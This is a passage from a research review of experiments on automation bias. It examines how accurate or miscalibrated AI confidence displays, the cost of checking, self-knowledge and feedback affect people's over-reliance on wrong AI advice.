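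For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. This time limit increased the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, but they abandoned a correct answer just as often, 19 times in 280 both with and without the limit. The paper suggests that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. But each group had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could be chance.

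### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis used the easier images, in which all the necessary features were at least partly visible.

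In trials with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. Both figures include trials in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates still understate people's susceptibility, because anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it.

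Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were less likely to think it more accurate than humans. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become widely familiar. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about as good as guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill.

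The study also reports "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are probably far too high. If the advice was right about half the time, they would mean that people rejected around nine-tenths of correct advice. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The figures are therefore poor evidence that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept good advice.

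Cadets responded more than the public to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but it could not help them here because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random.

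Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference in either group. Sánchez describes a similar result among physicians, whose diagnoses suffered about equally whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice. This tendency can't explain omission errors as easily, because a silent aid gives no advice to follow.

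### What expertise changes

Expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice, but no group in these experiments was immune. The very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Professional pilots followed the faulty checklist and the false fire alert, even though they had far more training than Skitka's students.

It is less clear that experts are better at telling good advice from bad. The experienced radiologists did about as well as their juniors with correct suggestions and much better with wrong ones. Better judgement of the suggestions could explain this, but so could paying less attention to all of them, because a skilled reader's own ratings would usually be right.

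The pathology experiment suggests that some of the effect is this simpler kind. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its estimate. The average was 0.51. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15. The least and most experienced groups therefore differed by about 0.18, though only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience. The measure covers both good and bad advice, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may also be ignoring accurate estimates.

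Expertise also helps less when an AI's error is failing to flag something. The British screening readers were professionals who could find most of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it. They found far fewer when they used the AI, which left those cancers unmarked and gave them no prompt to look closer.

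## What happens when people are shown accurate confidence?

Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could be wrong, but not how often. Other experiments have told people, either by giving the system's overall reliability or by showing a confidence level for each answer.

### Stated reliability

Skitka used written emergencies to test the effect of stated reliability. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to turn off. The computer and the gauges were each described as 50%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the nearest airport was either close or far.

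Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Random choices would also have averaged about zero, but the students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and chose each about half the time when the two were equally reliable.

Two similar studies, one with 69 students and an overheating car engine and the other with 61 students and a nuclear reactor, also found no overall preference for the computer, but they did find a preference for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, and −0.38 when the gauges indicated a problem and the computer did not. This preference may explain some of the errors in the simulated flights, where the aid wrongly told students to act.

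Skitka concluded that students who followed wrong instructions in the flights had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and believed the aid anyway. That is plausible, but the written scenarios were easier. Students had no joystick task to distract them, were shown the contradiction, and had a percentage for each side of it. The invoice clerk has a percentage for the screen but none for the printed total, and has to look at the paper to notice that the two disagree.

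### Confidence that changes from case to case

An aid's overall reliability is the same for every decision, so it can't help anyone choose which outputs to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots do better with information about the case in front of them. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

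The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. This is direct evidence that a confidence display can lead people to correct a decision they have already made. But these pilots could also see how the aircraft responded, whereas a clerk who approves a wrong payment may not learn of the mistake for weeks.

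Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran a similar test with an AI model and 72 members of the public. Participants guessed from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, they judged 40 people, answering first on their own and then choosing between their answer and the AI's. Half the participants saw a statement that the model was correct "*N times out of 10*" for similar people.

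The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Participants therefore saw a larger share of uncertain cases than usual, but the confidence figures stayed accurate because the researchers selected cases by confidence, not by whether the AI had erred. The midpoints of the five bands average 75%, which was also the AI's accuracy in the experiment.

As expected, participants shown the AI's confidence switched to its answer significantly more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. Without this information, participants switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to leave the question to the AI without seeing its answer.

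However, participants' accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI and the participants found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so being more willing to switch to its answer made little difference. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, so no rule based only on the displayed confidence could have been more accurate than accepting all of the AI's answers.

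To benefit from a low confidence figure, people need something better than the AI's answer to rely on. The experiment tried to provide this by hiding each person's marital status from the AI for half of the participants, who could see it themselves. This made no significant difference, but the AI was almost as accurate without this fact (83%) as with it (84%), so the participants' advantage was small. The invoice would give the clerk a much larger advantage.

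### Percentages and frequencies

Psychologists have long found that people reason better about "7 out of 10" than about "70%". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, the skin-cancer experiment, compared these formats. Fifty laypeople judged 15 photographs each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that got 12 of them right. Each group saw the AI's answer with either no confidence figure, an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency.

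None of the displays significantly changed how often people gave in to wrong advice. The table covers only cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had initially disagreed with it.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence figure | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Uncalibrated percentage | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 | 57% |
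| All displays | 46 of 86 | 53% |

The paper's discussion gives a higher figure, 73%, for switching to wrong advice, but this seems to have a different denominator. The 50 participants saw 150 wrong answers. They had already made the same mistake on their own in 64 cases and switched to it in another 46, which makes 110 of 150, or 73%. This figure therefore includes everyone who ended up agreeing with wrong advice. The 53% is a better measure of how often the advice changed their minds.

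With only about 20 cases per display, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. The AI's errors were also hard to spot from its confidence. Before calibration, it was 94% confident that one cancer was benign, although 86% of participants had initially classified that image correctly. It was 82% confident in a second wrong answer. Calibration lowered its confidence by only about eight percentage points on average, which would not have made such answers look doubtful.

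The frequency display had other benefits. It was the only display with which people switched more often when the AI was more confident. It also reduced false reassurance. When participants and the AI had made the same mistake, those who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw the frequency became about 3 points less confident. Participants did not rate the frequency as easier to understand than a percentage.

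It is unclear whether these benefits came from using frequencies. For an image with a calibrated confidence of 72%, the display showed that out of 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those would actually be benign. At 95% confidence, the second number would be about 90. The difference between a doubtful answer and a strong one therefore looks larger, because the second numbers differ by 39 and the confidence percentages by only 23. This alone might have made people notice the difference more.

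The income experiment used a simpler frequency, and its participants also responded to confidence. However, it had no percentage group for comparison, and in the next experiment people responded to ordinary percentages. Frequencies may be a better choice for the public, but the evidence that they reduce over-reliance is weak.

### Calibrated and miscalibrated displays

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared accurate and inaccurate AI confidence in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

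| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| "Misuse": switching to a wrong answer | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy from AI advice, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The results favour calibration, although even the calibrated group often switched to wrong answers. The paper does not give a clear denominator for misuse, but its figures are consistent if misuse is the share of the nine wrong suggestions in the main task that people switched to. On that reading, people in the calibrated group switched to about 2.5 wrong answers each, and those in the overconfident group to about 3.7. The two groups switched to correct answers almost equally often, so overconfidence added errors without helping people accept more good advice.

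"Calibrated" has a loose meaning here. Li and colleagues matched the AI's average confidence to its overall accuracy and let individual figures vary by up to 15 points around that average, so answers marked 80% were not necessarily right more often than those marked 60%. The experiment shows that exaggerated figures are harmful, but not how much people gain from figures that accurately show which answers are more likely to be right.

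Only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was accurate and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. This raised recognition of overconfidence to 74% and reduced misuse from 41% to 32%, but people also rejected more correct advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain in the first experiment. Warning people about an inaccurate display therefore worked less well than giving them an accurate one.

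In the logic-puzzle experiment, Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in a stronger sense. Their confidence labels perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones on the calibrated puzzles and were reversed on the miscalibrated ones. The accuracy gains of 20 and 2 percentage points therefore came from perfect and reversed labels, respectively, and real displays fall somewhere in between.

The experiment is more useful as a measure of how strongly labels influence people. Its results appear as odds, which convert to these approximate rates:

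| Situation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, AI was wrong: person gave up the right answer | 32% | 12% |
| Person was wrong, AI was right: person failed to correct the answer | 35% | 86% |

An ordinary calibrated system produces all four of these situations. Its high-confidence errors are rare, but people are more likely to accept them than low-confidence errors. People also ignore most of the correct advice that the system gives with low confidence. The size of these effects is uncertain because everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, and puzzles with different labels may have differed in difficulty.

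*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which calibrating a model's probabilities had no visible effect on people. In one, 150 people saw the probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the probability that a borrower would repay. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet people's trust in the model did not change significantly, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely as they did without calibration.

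An adjustment based on prospect theory had more effect. According to this psychological account of risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues therefore exaggerated the calibrated figures to compensate, so a true 80% would appear as about 90%. Decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely in both experiments.

This does not show that people decided better, because someone who follows the model's predictions more closely will also follow its mistakes more closely, and neither experiment measured over-reliance. The adjustment also makes the display inaccurate, which could mislead people who read the figure literally or learn from experience what it means. Still, the null result suggests that a calibration error of several points can be too small for the public to notice.

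### Confidence that better separates right from wrong

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied discrimination directly, using a measure equivalent to AUROC. They begin with an ideal user who knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level and switches to its answer when it is more likely to be right than their own. The user's final accuracy is then:

final accuracy = (share of own answers kept × own accuracy) + (share of AI answers used × accuracy of those answers)

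A less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better shows the user when to ignore it. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and one AI is right 75% of the time, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.60. By Li and Steyvers's formula, the ideal user would rely on this AI for about 78% of questions, on which it would be right 78% of the time, and reach a final accuracy of 76%. A second AI is right only 70% of the time, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.85. The ideal user would rely on it for about 61% of questions, on which it would be right 89% of the time, and reach a final accuracy of 81%.

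The calculation assumes that the person is just as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. That was not true in the income experiment, where people struggled with the same cases as the AI. If people's errors overlap with the AI's, better discrimination is worth less.

In a test of the theory, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. Each had help from an AI with a certain level of accuracy and discrimination. Discrimination is how clearly the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. People made better decisions when the AI was more discriminating, and some did better with a less accurate but more discriminating AI. This is the most relevant positive result for designers, because recalibrating the confidence figures can't supply discrimination.

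The best confidence figures to show may also depend on the user's own confidence, as with the handwritten invoices. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people playing an online card game. The AI was more useful to players when its confidence fitted theirs better. Adjusting its figures to be accurate at each level of the players' confidence improved both the fit and the players' results.

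This method requires an estimate of the user's confidence, which the display itself may change. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's. This can reduce underconfidence, but it can also worsen overconfidence. For example, a clerk who is right 70% of the time but feels 80% sure might feel 85% sure when working with a system that usually shows 95% confidence. The clerk would then be less able to judge whose answer to trust, even if the system's figure is accurate.

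### Is confidence better than the answer alone?

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested what a confidence display adds to an AI's answer in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. Six groups of 18 people answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = 0.004), but not in several of the others.

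A significant improvement in one group but not in another does not establish that the first improved more, especially with only 18 people in each. Chen and colleagues also found substantial over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 answers (46%) they had initially got right. This total combines all six groups, so it does not show whether the people who saw confidence figures were any more careful.

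*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares showing people an AI's confidence with showing them only its answer. In the main visual experiment, 100 people solved puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Participants were in groups of 20, each shown different information, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

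| | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI's answer and probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Share of the AI's errors corrected with probabilities | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy in other groups with AI help | 53.5% or more | 48.5% to 72.5% |

The probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone in either experiment. On the LSAT questions, people did best with explanations written by a language model, which raised accuracy to 72.5%. Even then, they corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

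Not every uncorrected error was over-reliance, because participants had to find the right answer themselves to correct one, and people without AI help solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles. The researchers also chose questions so that the AI would be wrong 40% of the time, so its probabilities may have been less accurate than they would be in normal use.

Participants in the visual experiment also left useful information in the display unused. For the group that saw probabilities, Cohen and colleagues replaced a participant's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's first choice was far enough ahead of its second. This simple rule raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, although the researchers devised it after the experiment and did not test it on new people.

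The rule did better than the participants because it accepted more of the AI's correct answers (95.0%, compared with their 75.8%). It corrected fewer of the AI's errors (31.2%, compared with their 37.5%). The participants' larger problem was therefore rejecting good advice, which fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that people relied on the AI too little.

More detailed displays can make over-reliance worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answer. Showing it for tokens (words or word fragments) increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Showing it for relations within the answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

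In another experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer to a question. The quality of the AI's explanation mattered more. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### How far do the results agree?

The table gives the main results. The last column mixes different measures, so its percentages are not a ranking.

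| Study | Display | Benefit | Remaining over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's scenarios | Stated reliability of both sources | People chose the more reliable source | No overall preference for the computer |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Continually updated confidence | Fewer stalls and more reversals | No comparable figure |
| Zhang and colleagues | "N times out of 10" | Switching followed confidence, but accuracy did not rise | No comparable figure |
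| *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* | Calibrated percentage or frequency | With frequencies, switching followed confidence | Switched in 59% of disagreements when the AI was wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Percentage matching average accuracy | Gain of 11.9 points, against 7.2 with overconfidence | 28% misuse |
| Fregosi and colleagues | High when right, low when wrong | Gain of 20 points, against 2 with reversed labels | Gave up 12% of right answers when the AI was wrong |
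| Nizri and colleagues | Calibrated probability | None detected over uncalibrated figures | Not measured |
| Li and Steyvers | Confidence with better discrimination | Better decisions | No comparable figure |
| *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* | Confidence adjusted to the user | Better results in a card game | No comparable figure |
| Chen and colleagues | AI confidence | Accuracy rose | Gave up 46% of right answers when the AI was wrong, all six groups combined |
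| Cohen and colleagues | Probability of each option | No significant gain over the answer alone | 62.5% to 65% of AI errors not corrected |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Uncertainty of individual tokens | No better detection of errors | More agreement with the AI |

Most of the evidence indicates that people follow an AI more when it displays more confidence. The exceptions are the percentages in the skin-cancer experiment and the question-answering results in *AI, Take the Wheel*. It is much less certain that confidence displays improve decisions. The gains are clearest when accurate confidence is compared with misleading or less informative confidence, and usually small or undetectable when it is compared with the same AI answer without a confidence figure. Both results can be true because a bad display can make decisions worse even if a good one helps little.

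McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is the strongest evidence that showing accurate confidence can prevent serious mistakes. It tested trained pilots, who had the skill to respond differently and the chance to switch to another response when one failed. Most later experiments used members of the public, who often had no better answer than the AI's and no chance to revise a decision after seeing its effects.

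In the experiments that measured how often people accepted wrong advice, no display came close to eliminating the problem. Some of that acceptance was reasonable, but participants also gave up many answers they had got right on their own, and seeing an accurate confidence figure often did not prevent this.

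## Why does over-reliance persist when the figure is right?

The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their automated aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Not knowing how reliable a system is can therefore explain only part of over-reliance, and an accurate confidence figure can remove only that part. The rest depends on what people pay attention to, how much effort checking takes, how well they know their own abilities and whether they learn that they were wrong.

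### Attention

A person with several tasks has to neglect some of them at any moment, and a machine that seems to be working is easy to neglect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with forty people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. In the main version, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

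Participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. This is compatible with the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, because each session lasted only half an hour, which is about as long as she said people can watch effectively.

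The constant condition included people whose routine was always unreliable, so a steady rate of failure, even a high one, seems to be enough for attention to drift. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a session. People with other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored, and they missed it more often late in the session than early.

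The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds this kind of complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", since training did make Skitka's second group of students follow fewer wrong instructions.

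The 1993 experiment applies only indirectly to confidence displays. Participants saw no confidence figure, and the failures were malfunctions that the routine had not reported, so there was no output to attach a figure to. A clerk who sees "95%" on four invoices out of five may stop reading the confidence label as well as the invoice. A figure that changes more often might hold attention better, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from one that was continually updated. But in the 1993 experiment the routine's actual failure rate varied, which gave participants a real reason to look more closely at some times than at others.

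### The cost of checking

People may also read the figure and decide that checking is not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics to this choice. In this account, people weigh what they would gain by doing the task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against the effort it would take.

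A simple inequality expresses the idea. Let c be the displayed confidence, which is accurate, and L the loss if an error goes uncorrected. A check costs k and has a chance d of exposing an error if there is one. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − c) × L. With a check, only the errors it misses do any harm, so the expected cost is (1 − c) × (1 − d) × L, plus k. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule:

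check if (1 − c) · d · L > k

Suppose the clerk's check catches 80% of errors, an error costs £100 and a check takes £5 worth of time. For an answer at 70% confidence, the check prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × £100 = £24, which is more than it costs. At 95% confidence, it prevents an average loss of only £4, so checking loses money. The break-even point is 93.75%. Checking all 800 of the clerk's 95% answers would cost £4,000 and save £3,200.

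The rule leads to a different decision when someone else bears most of the loss. If only a fifth of it falls on the clerk, checking a 70% answer saves the clerk £4.80 but costs £5, so the clerk doesn't check, even though checking would have saved £24 in total. The clerk has read an accurate figure correctly and acted rationally, but from the firm's point of view has still over-relied on the AI. The same applies when the loss falls on a patient or a loan applicant.

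People can also overestimate how good their checks are. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's problem-solving with AI over three waves, found that participants' confidence in their ability to verify answers exceeded their actual ability by 32.2 percentage points. By the rule above, overestimating d should make people check more, but it also makes them trust an answer too much once it passes the check. If the clerk's check catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, an answer with a 70% chance of being right that passes it has about an 8% chance of being wrong. If the check catches only 48% of errors, that chance is about 18%, and a clerk who believes it catches 80% will be much too confident.

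In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of searching for information with chatbots, some participants with high trust in chatbots accepted answers unchecked although they had fact-checking tools. Others asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. That takes little effort, but it is a weak check because a chatbot that has made a mistake may well repeat it.

The clerk paid £1,480 after seeing £1,840 on the paper. The effort of checking does not explain this, since correcting the amount would have taken seconds.

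### An experiment on effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort with a task much like the clerk's. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and asked whether an AI had read the greenhouse gas emissions from them correctly. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, basing the errors on ones a language model had made in earlier work, and showed no confidence figures. Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Each person judged ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

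As the effort explanation predicts, people who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct suggestions, so they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. With an AI that is wrong far less often than four times in seven, the extra work would lead to fewer mistakes in total, because people would have more correct answers to leave alone. It could still do more harm if the missed errors were serious.

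Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus of 75p if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no clear effect, but this is weak evidence that incentives don't matter, because the average participant could expect to gain only 7.5p from it, less than a penny per table, on top of the £1.95 they were paid for the task.

Response times suggest that people don't accept errors simply because they rush. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 on tables with correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own judgement was right or wrong. Many who accepted an error had apparently looked at the table for as long as those who caught it.

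### Trust in AI and in oneself

Beck and colleagues asked some participants about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the main task. People with more favourable attitudes later accepted more incorrect suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Unlike Skitka's students, these participants gave their views before they saw any suggestions, but the link could still be due to another difference between enthusiasts and sceptics.

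An AI's tone can have a similar influence. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. A warm tone is not evidence that an answer is correct, but a user swayed by it may accept an answer they would have doubted based on the confidence figure alone.

Even users who accept that the AI is 70% likely to be right must compare that figure with their own chances of being right without it to decide whether to follow it, and people often misjudge their own chances. Ma and colleagues studied this problem in *Are You Really Sure?* with three experiments, all using an income-guessing task like that of Zhang and colleagues.

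In the first experiment, 94 people answered alone, said how confident they were and then saw an AI's answer. About half also saw the AI's confidence, which was calibrated on the 20 cases used. They had a lower over-reliance score and a higher under-reliance score than the others, and were no more accurate. Seeing the AI's confidence seems to have made them more reluctant to follow it, but no better at choosing when to follow it. Across both groups, people whose confidence in their own answers was a poor match for their accuracy tended to score higher on over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40).

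The second experiment, in which 241 people worked without AI, compared ways to make their self-confidence more accurate. The two that worked were asking people to think of reasons their answer might be wrong and giving them feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Participants who got neither rated their own confidence as more appropriate than these two groups rated theirs, although it was less accurate. People therefore can't be expected to notice by themselves that their confidence is inaccurate.

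The third experiment tested whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they can better judge their own accuracy. Of 117 people, 57 first made 20 practice predictions with feedback, and then everyone worked with an AI that showed its confidence. The people who got feedback judged their own accuracy better, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. Their under-reliance fell, but their over-reliance did not change significantly.

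One possible reason is that most of the practice corrected overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Correcting their overconfidence should reduce under-reliance but not over-reliance. However, Ma and colleagues found no significant fall in overconfident answers when they counted them separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

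*Are You Really Sure?* suggests another reason, which is that people who follow whichever is more confident, themselves or the AI, will accept the AI's confident mistakes. The people with feedback did make more errors when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. But this can't be the main reason if the third experiment had the same mix of cases as the first, where only one of the AI's five wrong answers had high confidence. The other four had an average confidence of about 60%, and better self-knowledge should have helped people with those. With so few wrong answers per person, the experiment may also have missed a modest improvement.

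### Learning from mistakes

People can learn how far to trust a confidence figure if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, participants saw which colour an AI judged most common and how confident it was, then said whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants got immediate feedback on each of 50 answers, half of which were wrong on average.

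In the standard condition, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right. Participants accepted 48% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 18% in the last ten, while their acceptance of correct answers rose from 72% to 90%. Participants with an overconfident AI cut their acceptance of wrong answers from 62% to 19%, and those with an underconfident AI also adapted. Participants had more trouble when the confidence was reversed, so that high figures accompanied wrong answers. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time towards the end.

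This is the clearest evidence that people can overcome over-reliance with practice, but the task was unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Even the standard figures were not calibrated. Under the distributions Li and Steyvers used to generate them, answers shown with 60% confidence would be right about 96% of the time, and answers shown with 40% confidence about 4% of the time. Real confidence figures seldom separate right answers from wrong ones so sharply.

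Li and Steyvers also fitted a model of how participants learned. It has two quantities, a baseline trust b and a sensitivity w to the displayed confidence:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the user sees it = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every figure literally. Participants started with averages of about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so they treated an answer displayed at 50% as about 65% likely to be right, and one displayed at 95% as about 93% likely. Starting values varied widely between people, but a typical participant was more willing to accept low-confidence answers than the figures justified.

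After each trial, the model adjusts both quantities in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the user expected. Without feedback, there is no difference to measure, so the user's initial reading of the figure doesn't change. This fits the earlier finding that, without feedback, people found an assistant that was always wrong as persuasive as one that was always right. But every group in the experiment received feedback, and Li and Steyvers say only that learning would probably be harder if the outcome came late or never.

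Partial feedback could be worse than none. Suppose only one in five wrong payments is discovered, because overpaid suppliers stay quiet. Of 100 answers at 70% confidence, 30 are wrong, but the clerk hears about only six. The answers then appear to be right 94% of the time, just above the point at which checking stopped being worthwhile. A clerk who learns from experience would come to ignore the 70% figure, even though it is accurate.

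Good systems also give people fewer errors to learn from. If a clerk saw 50 answers with an accurate confidence figure of 95% and always found out whether each one was right, they would see two or three errors on average and have about an 8% chance of seeing none. The participants in the dot experiment saw about 25 errors.

### Shared responsibility

When several people are responsible for catching errors, each has less reason to check. Suppose a manager reviews the clerk's payments and catches 90% of the remaining errors. The clerk's check of a 70% answer now prevents an average loss of only £2.40, so it is no longer worth the £5 it costs. If the manager reasons the same way about the clerk, neither checks, and each believes the other has.

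The evidence for this in work with automation is suggestive. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's second experiment, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. People may also share responsibility with the machine, as some of Skitka's students said they did.

A confidence display might make this worse if people take the figure to mean that someone has already checked the answer. That may be why one of the displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* led people to search less.

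### Cases that are hard for everyone

The checking rule uses the same value of d, the chance that a check exposes an error, for every answer. But d is probably lowest for the answers the AI is most likely to get wrong, as Zhang and colleagues suspected was true in their income experiment.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how much d can vary within a single task:

| Error in the AI's suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
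|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke one of the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them to see the mistake. On another table, the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because seeing that it was right required knowing how companies account for electricity. The error in the clerk's case, £1,480 for £1,840, is of the easiest kind to spot.

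People seem to be partly aware of this. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study with about 22 participants, 68.2% said they could verify an AI's answer to a difficult problem and 59.1% said so for the most complex ones, a difference of two people. Those who consulted ChatGPT were also more likely to believe its answer was correct than to say they could prove it.

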